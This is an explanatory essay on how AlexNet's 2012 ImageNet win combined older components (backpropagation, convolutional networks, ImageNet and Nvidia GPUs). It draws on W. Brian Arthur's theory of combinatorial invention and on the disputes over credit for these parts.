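# The deep learning breakthrough of 2012 as a combination of older components

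## What does it mean to say that deep learning was assembled from older parts?

AlexNet is an image recognition program that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto and described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It won the 2012 ImageNet contest, a yearly competition, begun in 2010, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses allowed per photograph, AlexNet missed the right category 15.3% of the time. Without the extra ImageNet photographs the team had used in training, its error rate was 16.4%. The best rival entry, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%, and ImageNet's official results put the next two teams within a percentage point of Tokyo. The win turned artificial intelligence towards deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. *Persistence Paradox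 in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats AlexNet as the widely acknowledged start of that shift, which most machine learning researchers had not expected. Yet the usual history of AlexNet describes components that already existed.

### Networks, training and the contest score

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the outputs of units in the layer below, multiplies each one by an adjustable number called a weight, and adds up the results. In slides with the same title as the paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) write the sum for a unit with three inputs as

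x = w₁f(z₁) + w₂f(z₂) + w₃f(z₃)

The unit then passes on f(x), where f is a simple fixed formula. This formula must be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single one. The bottom layer of AlexNet holds the colour values of the pixels, and the top layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network has about 650,000 units between these two layers, with 60 million weights. Two networks may differ only in their weights, even if one can tell a leopard from a cherry and the other can't.

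Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start as small random numbers, and training improves them by a long run of small corrections, a procedure called gradient descent. The program processes a batch of images whose right answers it has, measures its error E, and works out for each weight w whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves every weight a little way in the helpful direction. In its plain form the rule is

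w ← w − ε · ∂E/∂w

where ε is a small step size and ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. (Backpropagation, a method from earlier decades, finds all the slopes in one backward sweep through the layers.) AlexNet corrected its weights after every 128 images and went through 1.2 million images about 90 times. That comes to roughly 840,000 corrections, which took five to six days.

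The right answers come from a labelled dataset, a set of examples that people have marked one by one. ImageNet held over 15 million labelled photographs in about 22,000 categories, and the contest used a portion of them. A network with 60 million weights can fit its training images closely and still fail on new ones, so the organisers scored every entry on a test set of 150,000 images kept out of training. They did not release the test labels for 2012, which stopped teams from tuning their programs to the answers. The contest score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose right label is not among the program's five best guesses. Random guessing would give 99.5%. Allowing five guesses is reasonable because some photographs show several things and the label names only one of them.

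### Arthur's account of combination

W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, has developed the idea of assembly from older parts more fully than most. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) defines a technology as any means to a human purpose, so algorithms count as well as engines. Every technology consists of components, and each component is also a technology because it has its own job. This nesting can go five or six layers deep. Every technology is based on what Arthur calls a principle, the idea of using some effect for some purpose. For example, the reflection of radio waves off metal is an effect, or phenomenon, and using the echoes to find aircraft is a principle.

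Arthur's favourite example is the laser printer, which Gary Starkweather developed at Xerox in the early 1970s. Arthur (2009) points out in *Does Technology Evolve?* that the computer, the laser and the Xerox copying drum already existed. Starkweather's idea was to use a computer to steer a laser beam across the drum. The laser had to switch on and off 50 million times a second. It was too heavy to swing, so Starkweather kept it still and moved the beam with a spinning mirror, whose many facets had to line up to within six seconds of arc. Machining the mirror to that tolerance cost too much, but a specially designed lens made it unnecessary. Joining existing parts can take far more work than thinking of the combination, and Arthur warns that access to the building blocks is not enough.

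Once a new technology works, it can become a component of later ones, though most never do. *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution* (Arthur, 2016) describes a computer experiment that Arthur ran with Wolfgang Polak. Their program started with one elementary logic circuit and a wish list of useful ones. It combined circuits at random and kept every circuit that met a need as a part for building others. A full adder, a circuit for adding binary digits, appeared after about 32,000 steps, and adders for two, three and four bits followed quickly. By 250,000 steps the program had built an eight-bit adder, one of some 10^177,554 possible circuits of that size, which a direct random search would never find. The program succeeded only because the wish list also included simpler circuits that it could build along the way.

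Recombination cannot explain all new technology, since nobody could build a magnetic resonance scanner by rearranging flint. Arthur identifies a second source of novelty, which is putting newly discovered phenomena to use. For example, physicists discovered that they could affect the spin of certain atomic nuclei, others turned the effect into a way of measuring, and that technique became a building block for later technologies.

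Arthur reserves the word "invention" for a technology that achieves its purpose through a new principle. Watt's steam engine does not qualify, because it added a separate condenser to Newcomen's engine but kept the same principle. Arthur allows for borderline cases, and AlexNet is one. Tokyo's program computed hand-designed descriptions of each photograph and learned only how to weigh them, while AlexNet also learned the descriptions themselves from raw pixels. This principle was different from the one behind the rival entries, but Yann LeCun had already used it to read handwritten numbers more than two decades earlier.

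### Three claims in one

Writers who say that deep learning was assembled from older parts make three different claims, any one of which could be true while the other two are false. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) emphasizes scale, with old algorithms applied to much larger datasets, and calls deep learning probably the best example. Krizhevsky and colleagues, in an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, call the labelled dataset the essential missing ingredient. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history for the Computer History Museum, argues that AlexNet mattered because it was the first to combine deep networks, big datasets and GPUs (graphics processing units, chips built to draw video games).

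1. The age claim: the parts of AlexNet existed before AlexNet did.
2. The origin claim: people had made some of those parts for other purposes.
3. The joining claim: the gain came from putting the parts together, and not from a new idea.

Publication dates and sales records can show whether the parts of deep learning existed before 2012. Showing that they were made for other purposes requires evidence of what their makers intended, and it will not be true of every part, since LeCun's networks were designed to recognise images from the start. The original purpose matters because a part made for another market becomes available when that market demands it, regardless of what AI researchers need.

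The claim about joining the parts is much harder to establish. It requires experiments that remove or replace one part at a time, and a check on whether anyone had joined the same parts before. Hsu also reports that DanNet, a neural network that Dan Cireşan and others trained on GPUs in Switzerland, won four image recognition contests in 2011 on smaller datasets. DanNet had therefore already combined a neural network with GPUs, and AlexNet added ImageNet and some changes to the network.

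"Not from a new idea" also needs qualification. Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, object to theories of combination on the ground that someone needs a reason to try one combination rather than another. Fifty elements allow over a quadrillion combinations, and checking one a minute would take more than two billion years. For AlexNet, the reason came from Sutskever, who believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data and in 2011 talked Krizhevsky into training one on ImageNet. If that belief counts as a new idea, the joining claim is false. The version worth testing is the narrower claim that no new component was responsible for the gain.

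Arthur's other source of novelty suggests a rival explanation for AlexNet's success. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) describes a puzzle from the deep learning years: networks with more weights than training examples handled new examples well, though classical statistics gave little reason to expect this. AlexNet had about fifty weights for every training image. It overfit, and its makers had to take special measures to limit this, but it worked. Perhaps it succeeded because the old parts, once combined, were finally big enough to exploit a poorly understood effect. If so, "combination" describes how people came upon the effect but doesn't explain why the system did so well.

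### Which parts count as old?

If every component consists of further components, the age of the parts depends on how finely one divides them. AlexNet as a whole was new in 2012, but it can be divided into additions, multiplications and comparisons of two numbers, none of which were new even in 1912. The same is true of every other computer program, so saying that a program was assembled from older parts is uninformative when the parts are this small.

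Patent lawyers know this difficulty because the law refuses patents on obvious inventions, and challengers often try to show that every part was already known. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex, Inc.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that most if not all inventions rely on "building blocks long since uncovered". For that reason, the court held, proof that each element was known does not make the whole obvious. It can matter whether a skilled person would have had a reason to combine them. Patent records also suggest that inventions commonly reuse old parts. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues treated the classification codes on US patents from 1790 to 2010 as a list of building blocks, and found that new combinations appeared at a steady rate while the introduction of new blocks slowed sharply. According to Lab Manager's *The Language of Invention*, the slowdown in new codes began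 after 1870. We should therefore expect a breakthrough to be made largely of old parts, and the fact that AlexNet was is not very interesting. It is more useful to ask which parts it used, how old they were, and how much each contributed.

Saying that deep learning was assembled from older parts requires a fixed rule for what counts as an older part. No natural rule exists. Felin and Singell compare counting components to counting the things in a room, where it is unclear whether a crack in the table counts as one. The test used here is a convention, but it can be applied to both AlexNet and later systems. A component counts as old if somebody had already published or sold it, it worked by itself, and it entered the combination without essential change.

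The first condition defines a component as whatever its makers published or sold as a unit. If a component turns out to have been altered, it can't be divided into smaller and smaller pieces until only unaltered ones remain. There is no minimum age. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off half the units in a layer, meets the condition even though its inventors, who included AlexNet's three builders, published it only in 2012. The lag between a part's appearance and its use therefore has to be given alongside the verdict.

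A component "worked by itself" if it did some job people wanted done, even if it had not beaten its rivals at recognising photographs. LeCun's networks could read numbers and GPUs could draw games, so a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI went too far in concluding, citing Arthur, that only the combination of AlexNet's parts worked. As for the last condition, a change is essential if it alters the operation that defines the component. Making the component bigger or running it with other settings does not count.

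The GPU clearly counts as an older part. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, in a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. The cards were on general sale and already worked for drawing three-dimensional graphics, and nobody modified them. Krizhevsky and colleagues instead adapted the network to the cards. Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half of the units on each card and let the halves communicate only at certain layers. The software that made this kind of network run quickly on the cards was at most partly an older part, because Krizhevsky had written a first version for a smaller dataset and extended it for ImageNet. That programming belongs to the work of joining the parts, like Starkweather's lens.

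Normalisation is harder. In 2009 Kevin Jarrett and colleagues had published a step called local contrast normalisation, which adjusts a unit's output to the activity around it and, in doing so, subtracts the average of that activity. AlexNet contains a similar step with an altered formula. Writing a for a unit's output, it computes

b = a / (k + α Σa²)^β

where the sum runs over a few neighbouring filters at the same spot in the image, and k, α and β are constants. Strong neighbours thus damp a unit down, but nothing subtracts the average. Is that an essential change? Contrast is a difference from the surroundings, and without the subtraction the step no longer measures one. Krizhevsky and colleagues say as much, and suggest "brightness normalization" as the better name. By the test the component is new, if only just. It lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points compared with no normalisation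 at all. They report no comparison with Jarrett's version, so how much of that gain the alteration itself brought is unknown.

AlexNet also replaced the usual formula for its units, but with one that Vinod Nair and Hinton had already published in 2010. Units in earlier networks typically used f(x) = tanh(x), a curve that flattens out at both ends. AlexNet used f(x) = max(0, x), without altering it, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The new formula did not change the defining operation of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position of the image. The convolutional network and the formula are therefore both old, although *Dissipative Learning* lists their pairing as an architectural innovation, on a level with the data and the GPUs. The pairing mattered much more than the normalisation step. In a trial on a small dataset,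 a network with the newer formula reached the same training error six times faster, and Krizhevsky and colleagues write that with the traditional units they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet.

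## Where did the four main parts come from, and what were they built for?

AlexNet had four main parts: backpropagation (its training method), the convolutional network (its design), ImageNet (its labelled photographs) and the GPU (its chip). The oldest, backpropagation, began as a way to estimate rounding errors. The newest, ImageNet, had been public for three years when AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

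### How backpropagation works

To correct a network's weights, the training program needs the slope of the error with respect to each weight. It could find the slopes one at a time by changing a weight slightly, running the network again, measuring the change in the error, and restoring the weight. For AlexNet, that would take 60 million extra runs for a single correction. Backpropagation finds all 60 million slopes with roughly as much computation as a few runs.

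Backpropagation relies on the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. Under this rule, slopes along a path are multiplied together. If a small change in a produces a change three times as large in b, and a change in b produces one twice as large in c, then a change in a produces a change six times as large in c.

The smallest network with two layers of weights has one input x, one middle unit h and one output y. We leave out the nonlinear formula f to keep the numbers simple.

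h = w₁x

y = w₂h

Let x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2. Running the network forwards gives h = 0.5 and y = 1. Suppose the right answer is d = 2. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, took half the squared difference as their measure of error, which here gives

E = ½(y − d)² = ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5

The backward pass starts at the output. There the slope of the error is

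∂E/∂y = y − d = −1

The minus sign means that a higher output would lower the error. Multiplying by h gives the slope for the upper weight, and multiplying by w₂ carries the slope down to the middle unit:

∂E/∂w₂ = −1 × h = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

∂E/∂h = −1 × w₂ = −1 × 2 = −2

One more multiplication, by the input, gives the slope for the lower weight:

∂E/∂w₁ = −2 × x = −2 × 1 = −2

With a step size of 0.1, w₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and w₂ from 2 to 2.05. The new output is 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.16. w₁ changes four times as much as w₂ because w₂ doubles the effect of a change in w₁ on the output, while the signal of 0.5 entering w₂ halves the effect of a change in w₂.

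The program saves computation by reusing the −2 at the middle unit. In a deeper network, it would use that number to work out the layer below instead of starting again from the output. In a real network, a unit usually feeds many units above it, and the program adds up what comes back from all of them. Each unit also applies its formula f, so the program multiplies by the slope of f at the value the unit had.

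The slope of f was a problem for the earliest neural networks. Their units jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold. A jump is flat on both sides, so the backward pass would multiply everything by zero and give no information about how to adjust the lower weights. Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, tells how Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, who built one of the first learning machines in the early 1960s, tried for years to train two layers of such units before giving up. Rumelhart and colleagues instead used units with a smooth S-shaped response.

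Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, shows that computing all the slopes of a single number with a backward pass takes at most a small fixed multiple of the work needed to compute the number itself, however many weights there are. The multiple is three if only multiplications are counted. The work grows in proportion to the number of outputs whose slopes are needed, but training a network needs the slopes of only one number, the error. The method uses a lot of memory because the backward pass needs the values from the forward pass in reverse order, and the simplest way to have them is to store them all.

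### Who invented backpropagation

In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a member of the first computer science class at the University of Helsinki, was working on a master's thesis about rounding errors. A computer keeps only so many digits, so every step of a long calculation can introduce a tiny error. Linnainmaa wanted to know how much each error changed the final result, which is given by the slope of the result with respect to each intermediate value. His method computed all of these slopes in one sweep, from the end of the calculation back to its beginning. He told Griewank that it occurred to him while he was sitting in a park in Copenhagen.

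This is the same algorithm. If the final result is a network's error and the starting values include its weights, Linnainmaa's procedure yields exactly the slopes needed to train the network. He did not have this use in mind, and he did not promote the method as an efficient way to compute slopes. He published some of the results in English only in 1976, and they drew little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

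Engineers had used a similar method since about 1960 in control theory, the mathematics of steering things such as missiles, where they sent slopes backwards through the stages of a process. In the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, Schmidhuber (2014) says that these early versions passed a full table of slopes from one stage to the next and did not explicitly exploit missing connections. He therefore credits Linnainmaa with the first explicit and efficient version that works on any network. Others found the method while modelling chemical plants, optimising electronic circuits and writing compilers. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose slopes could not be computed in about as few steps as the function itself.

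Unlike Linnainmaa, Paul Werbos wanted to train neural networks. According to the interview that Liu quotes, Werbos arrived at backpropagation around 1971, as a doctoral student at Harvard, by trying to turn Freud's idea of "psychic energy" into equations. His committee was sceptical and told him to find a sponsor. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, declined. He told Werbos that everybody knew a neuron puts out a 1 or a 0, but Werbos's method needed outputs that varied smoothly. Werbos then wrote up a simplified version, which the committee called too trivial for a Harvard thesis.

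Werbos designed backpropagation for neural networks, but he first put it to practical use in political forecasting. He had help from Karl Deutsch, a political scientist with a theory of nationalism that ten graduate students had tried and failed to fit to data. Werbos fitted it with backpropagation and got his doctorate in 1974. Schmidhuber dates the method's first application to neural networks to a paper Werbos published in 1981.

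David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, reinvented backpropagation in 1982 by extending a learning rule for networks with a single layer of weights. Hinton, who was working with Rumelhart, first argued that it could not work, then objected that training would get stuck at a poor solution that no small change could improve. Hinton then spent more than a year on a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, which proved very slow. When he returned to backpropagation, he asked his research group for a volunteer to program it. All ten students refused, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend.

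The 1986 paper added a demonstration. In one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six on/off inputs to tell whether the input pattern was symmetrical about its centre. No single input carries any evidence about symmetry, so the network has to compute intermediate values between input and output. With two middle units, it learned the task in 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. In the trained network, inputs at equal distances from the centre had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the contributions from a symmetrical pattern cancelled out.

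In another experiment, the network had to learn 104 facts about two families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. Each fact linked a person, a relationship and a second person. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, which carried no other information about them. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the facts, and it got the other four right. When they examined the middle units, they found that one represented nationality, another generation and another the branch of the family. The network had learned these categories without being given them, much as AlexNet later learned its own description of photographs on a far larger scale.

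The paper acknowledges that David Parker and Yann LeCun had discovered variants independently. It mentions neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos, and this omission has caused most of the later dispute over credit. Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, and in April 2020 Schmidhuber published a long critique accusing the prize committee of crediting Hinton with other people's inventions. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports Hinton's reply that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, that Rumelhart had done so independently, long after people in other fields, and that the three of them had not known the history when they published. Hinton did claim to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and he said this was what made it popular.

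The argument started up again when Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for 2024. Stephen Grossberg, another pioneer of neural networks, objected in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* that Shun'ichi Amari, Werbos and Parker had all developed backpropagation earlier. (By Werbos's account Grossberg was one of the sponsors he approached at Harvard, and told him that the work was either wrong or already done.)

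Liu judges the claims by who was first and whose work later researchers built on. By Liu's account, Linnainmaa had priority but no influence on neural networks, Rumelhart had influence but no priority, and Werbos had both. This seems generous to Werbos, since Rumelhart said he had no idea Werbos had worked on the problem, and Rumelhart's version spread. Hinton and Schmidhuber agree that others came first and that the 1986 paper made the method popular, but they disagree about how much its authors owed to predecessors they hadn't read. The link from the 1986 paper to AlexNet is clear, since Hinton co-wrote both papers.

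### Convolutional networks

The design of AlexNet goes back to experiments on cats. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual part of a cat's brain while showing the animal light and dark spots. The cells stayed silent. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that after several hours with one cell, they slid in a black dot and the cell went off "like a machine gun". They found that many of these cells respond to edges. Hubel and Wiesel called a cell simple if it fires for an edge at one angle in one place. A complex cell, as *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* describes it, fires for an edge at its preferred angle anywhere within a larger area. Hubel and Wiesel were studying physiology in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962) and did not have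 a machine in mind.

Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this into a network. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes alternating layers of two kinds. The cells in the first kind detect features and are arranged in sheets. All the cells in a sheet have the same input weights and differ only in which patch of the image they cover, so if a pattern moves, another cell in the same sheet responds to it. In the layer above, a cell responds whenever at least one cell in a small area of the sheet below is strongly active, so a slight shift makes no difference to it. After several such pairs of layers, the cells at the top recognise whole patterns wherever they appear.

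Fukushima trained this network without labels or an error to reduce, and so without backpropagation. Whenever he presented a pattern, the program picked out the cells that responded most strongly, at most one per sheet, and strengthened the inputs that had made them respond. It then copied the change to every other cell in the sheet. Over many presentations, each sheet became tuned to a different feature. In a computer simulation, each pattern came to activate one cell in the last layer, wherever the pattern appeared. Fukushima gave two reasons for wanting such a network. A model that recognised patterns as people do would be a clue to how the brain does it, and the machines then on sale for reading printed characters made mistakes when a character was out of position.

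The neocognitron used the same formula as AlexNet, max(0, x), thirty years before the paper by Nair and Hinton. Its feature cells pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

LeCun's contribution was to train a network of this kind with backpropagation. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used 9,298 handwritten digits from zip codes on mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Each digit was a 16 by 16 grid of grey values, which they placed on a blank 28 by 28 background so that the filters would not run over the edge.

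The first layer slides a filter of 5 by 5 weights across this grid. At each position, it multiplies each of the 25 values under the filter by the corresponding weight, then adds up the products and one constant. There are 24 by 24 positions, so the result is a map of 576 numbers showing where the filter's feature occurs in the image. The layer has four filters, so it produces four maps. The next layer averages each block of 2 by 2 numbers, which halves the resolution and makes the exact position of the feature matter less. A second pair of layers repeats both steps on the maps, and ten output units, one for each digit, take the result as input.

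Backpropagation needs only one small adjustment to train a network with shared weights. The same weight acts at 576 places and has a slope at each, so the program combines the 576 slopes and makes the same change everywhere. Rumelhart and colleagues had already described this in 1986 for networks that reuse their weights at successive moments, and LeCun's team cites Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams for weight sharing. The team described its design, with its alternating layers, as "reminiscent of the Neocognitron" and named backpropagation as the notable difference. By Arthur's definition, LeCun's network is itself a combination of the neocognitron's layout and the 1986 training method.

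LeCun's network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights. Training took three days on a workstation. The network misclassified 3.4% of 2,707 handwritten and printed test digits, and all the mistakes were on handwritten ones. Rejecting the 9% of handwritten digits with the least confident classifications reduced the error rate on the remaining handwritten digits to 1%. LeCun's team thought this was about as good as any method of the time. They also ran the trained network on an ordinary signal-processing chip, where it classified more than 30 digits a second.

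Cutting the number of weights was the point of the design. LeCun and colleagues argued that a network in which every unit connects to every input would have far too many weights to do well on new examples. AlexNet's first layer shows how much this matters for photographs. The input is 224 pixels on each side with three colour values per pixel, 150,528 numbers in all, and Krizhevsky's team counted 253,440 units in the first layer. Wiring every number to every unit would take about 38 billion weights. If each unit sees only a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, it needs 363 weights, and the whole layer about 92 million. AlexNet goes further and uses one filter for all the units in a map. It has 96 filters, which makes

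11 × 11 × 3 × 96 = 34,848

weights, about a millionth of the number for full wiring. Sharing a filter doesn't save any arithmetic, however. The computer still has to apply the filter at every position, which comes to some 92 million multiplications per photograph for this one layer.

People also disagree about who deserves credit for convolutional networks. Schmidhuber writes that the neocognitron introduced them, while Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* calls them a type of network LeCun had developed. Fukushima was first with the defining idea, the shared filter, and published preliminary reports in 1979. But an old component must also have done useful work, and the neocognitron had only recognised test patterns in a simulation. LeCun's network read real zip codes, and by the mid-1990s banks were using its successors to process cheques. The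 date of LeCun's network, 1989, is therefore the safer one for the component AlexNet used.

### ImageNet

Before ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li had built an image collection as a doctoral student at Caltech. It had 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, and she checked them herself over a few months. She learned from it that recognition programs tended to do better with more, and more varied, examples. Other researchers began to use the set to compare their programs. Li had come across an estimate by Irving Biederman, who studied human vision, that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object. When she started as a professor at Princeton in January 2007, she wanted a collection on that scale.

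Three existing services made this possible. The categories came from WordNet, a database that organised 140,000 English words. Li's group removed the verbs, the adjectives and the nouns for things that can't be seen, such as "truth", and kept about 22,000 kinds of object, from ambulance to zucchini. They found candidate pictures through web image search, where most of the results for "zucchini" will show one. Someone then had to confirm that each candidate showed the right object. This is much easier than naming the object from scratch, but there were millions of candidates.

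Li planned to hire Princeton undergraduates. She and her student Jia Deng streamlined the work as far as they could, for instance by downloading the pictures in advance so that nobody had to wait for them, but calculated that it would still take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk saved the project by cutting the time to about two years. Amazon had opened the website a couple of years earlier, and anyone could use it to pay people around the world to do small tasks. Understanding AI, which takes this story from Li's memoir, reports that the final set had 14 million pictures and that three people looked at each one.

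Few of Li's colleagues saw the point of ImageNet. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", and many doubted that the recognition programs of the day could benefit from so many pictures. The conference that accepted the ImageNet paper in 2009 put it in a poster session, where researchers stand beside a printed summary and explain their work to anyone who stops. Li started the yearly contest partly to get people to use the collection. Eleven teams took part in 2010 and fewer in 2011. Both winners used support vector machines, an established method that learns a boundary between categories, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

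Those doubts were reasonable on the evidence available before 2012. Li built ImageNet for image recognition, the task AlexNet performed, by whatever method. The doubts show that she did not build it for neural networks in particular. Her group was hardly thinking about neural networks, and her first reaction to AlexNet's win was disbelief.

### Graphics chips

A three-dimensional game stores its objects as many thousands of points. To show them from a new angle, the computer multiplies the coordinates of every point by the same small grid of numbers, and it repeats this many times a second. The calculation for each point is independent of the others, so a chip with hundreds of simple calculators can work on hundreds of points at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of the same operation. The computer multiplies the outputs of one layer by a grid of weights to get the inputs to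 the next, and it can calculate all the units in a layer at the same time. The backward pass multiplies by the same grids in the other direction.

Schmidhuber reports that GPUs speed up training fifty times or more. Understanding AI puts the gain over an ordinary processor in the hundreds for the cards Krizhevsky used, which had 512 small calculators each. Engineers had also made chips specifically for neural networks in the 1990s, but GPUs had a large, competitive games market that drove their price down.

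Nvidia released what it called the first GPU in 1999. By the mid-2000s its chief executive, Jensen Huang, believed that scientists could use GPUs for heavy calculations like weather simulation and the search for oil. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a programming system for this purpose, which Hsu says was released in 2007. A CUDA programmer writes a short program for one of the chip's small calculators, and the chip runs many copies of it at once on different pieces of the data. Investors disliked the expense, and downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Huang wasn't thinking specifically about neural networks, and Nvidia was slow to notice them. Hinton's group trained a speech recognition network with CUDA in 2009, but when Hinton then asked Nvidia for a free card, the company refused.

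Understanding AI says that AlexNet would not have been possible without CUDA. This may be a little too strong, since Schmidhuber traces GPU programs for neural networks back to 2004, before CUDA existed. But Krizhevsky did write AlexNet's program in CUDA, which must have made the work much easier.

### How old the parts were, and whether they were borrowed

The table has two rows each for backpropagation, the convolutional network and the GPU, because AlexNet used a different form of each from the original.

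| Part | First form | Original purpose | Years until 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, the algorithm | Linnainmaa's thesis, 1970 | Estimating rounding errors | 42 |
| Backpropagation, shown to learn features in a neural network | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | Training networks with middle layers | 26 |
| Convolutional network, the layout | Fukushima's neocognitron, 1979 | Modelling vision and reading characters | 33 |
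| Convolutional network, trained with backpropagation | LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | Reading handwritten zip codes | 23 |
| ImageNet | Li's group, 2009 | Training and comparing image recognition programs of any kind | 3 |
| GPU | Nvidia, 1999 | Drawing video games | 13 |
| CUDA | Nvidia, 2006–07 | Scientific computing in general | 5–6 |

All four main parts of AlexNet existed before it did, but only backpropagation and the convolutional network were decades old. ImageNet had existed for three years. The GPU product line was 13 years old, though the cards in Krizhevsky's bedroom were newer.

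The claim that people made some of the parts for other purposes is true, but only the GPU and its software clearly fit it. LeCun, Li and Fukushima all wanted machines that recognise images, though Fukushima was also interested in the brain. An earlier use of a method in another field isn't evidence that this field borrowed it. Linnainmaa's work on backpropagation came before Rumelhart's, but Rumelhart invented the method independently to train networks, and nobody at Toronto got it from Linnainmaa. AlexNet would presumably have used the same method if Linnainmaa had written his thesis about something else.

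Li, by contrast, made ImageNet for computer vision, but she relied on WordNet, image search and Mechanical Turk, which all came from outside the field. Without Mechanical Turk, her students would have needed until about 2025 to label the images.

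## What was new in the 2012 network, and how much did it matter?

To combine the four main parts, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had to choose the layers, prevent a network with 60 million weights from overfitting the training photographs, and write software fast enough to train it. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes several features of the network as new or unusual, and reports an effect on the error rate for most of them.

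### Eight layers

AlexNet has eight layers of weights, and the first five are convolutional. The first applies 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, which move across the photograph four pixels at a time. The second has 256 filters of 5 by 5, and the next three have 384, 384 and 256 filters of 3 by 3. After the first, second and fifth layers, a pooling step shrinks the layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small window. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. Two of them have 4,096 units each, and the final one has a unit for each of the 1,000 categories.

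Based on the layer sizes, the five convolutional layers have about 2.3 million weights and the three fully connected layers have about 58.6 million, so overfitting was mainly a problem in the fully connected layers. The convolutional layers required most of the arithmetic, and therefore most of the computing time, because they apply each shared filter at many positions. The team's contest slides, also titled *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a total of 630 million connections, about nine tenths of which must be in the convolutional layers.

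LeCun's 1998 digit reader, LeNet-5, had much the same layout as AlexNet but fewer layers and about 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many. The extra depth helped, because when Krizhevsky's team removed any one of AlexNet's middle layers, the top-1 error (the share of photographs for which the program's first guess is wrong) rose by about two percentage points.

### Features with a measured effect

The network was split over two graphics cards. Its top-5 error was 1.2 points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, so the gain came from the network's larger size. Filters in the third layer took input from both cards, while those in the fourth took input only from their own card. Cireşan's group had already used a similar design with completely separate columns. In every run, the split also led the first-layer filters on one card to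 largely ignore colour and those on the other to specialise in it. *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (Krizhevsky, 2014) presented a new way to spread training over several GPUs and reported that it scaled significantly better than all the alternatives.

The altered normalisation step, local response normalisation, also lowered the error by 1.2 points. The idea came from lateral inhibition, the way active nerve cells suppress the cells around them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, the step cut a smaller network's error from 13% to 11%. Later designers mostly left it out. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas left it out even of the close copy of AlexNet they tested in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016). They trained this copy on smaller versions of the ImageNet photographs and changed one thing at a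 time. Batch normalisation, a newer method that rescales the values inside the network using averages over a batch of images, lowered the copy's top-1 error by 2.8 points.

Overlapping pooling contributed least, at 0.3 points. Earlier networks typically divided each map into separate blocks and kept one value per block. AlexNet's windows are three units wide but only two units apart, so neighbouring windows overlap by one unit. The gain may not be general. In the copy that Mishkin's team trained, separate 2 by 2 blocks gave a top-1 error 1.3 points lower than overlapping windows did. The team attributed this to the size of the final map, which was 4 by 4 with separate blocks and 3 by 3 with overlapping windows. When they added a border of zeros, the overlapping windows left a 5 by 5 map and did better than the separate blocks. VGGNet, a widely copied network from 2014, went back to separate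 blocks, as did a 15-layer network in *Fast and Accurate Deep Network Learning by Exponential Linear Units (ELUs)* (Clevert, Unterthiner and Hochreiter, 2015).

Krizhevsky's team also altered AlexNet's training photographs. Each time the program used a photograph, it cut out a random 224-by-224-pixel patch from the 256-by-256 image and sometimes flipped it left to right. By the team's count, this multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar. Other groups had used this method before. The team gives no figure for its effect on the error rate, but without it they would have had to use much smaller networks.

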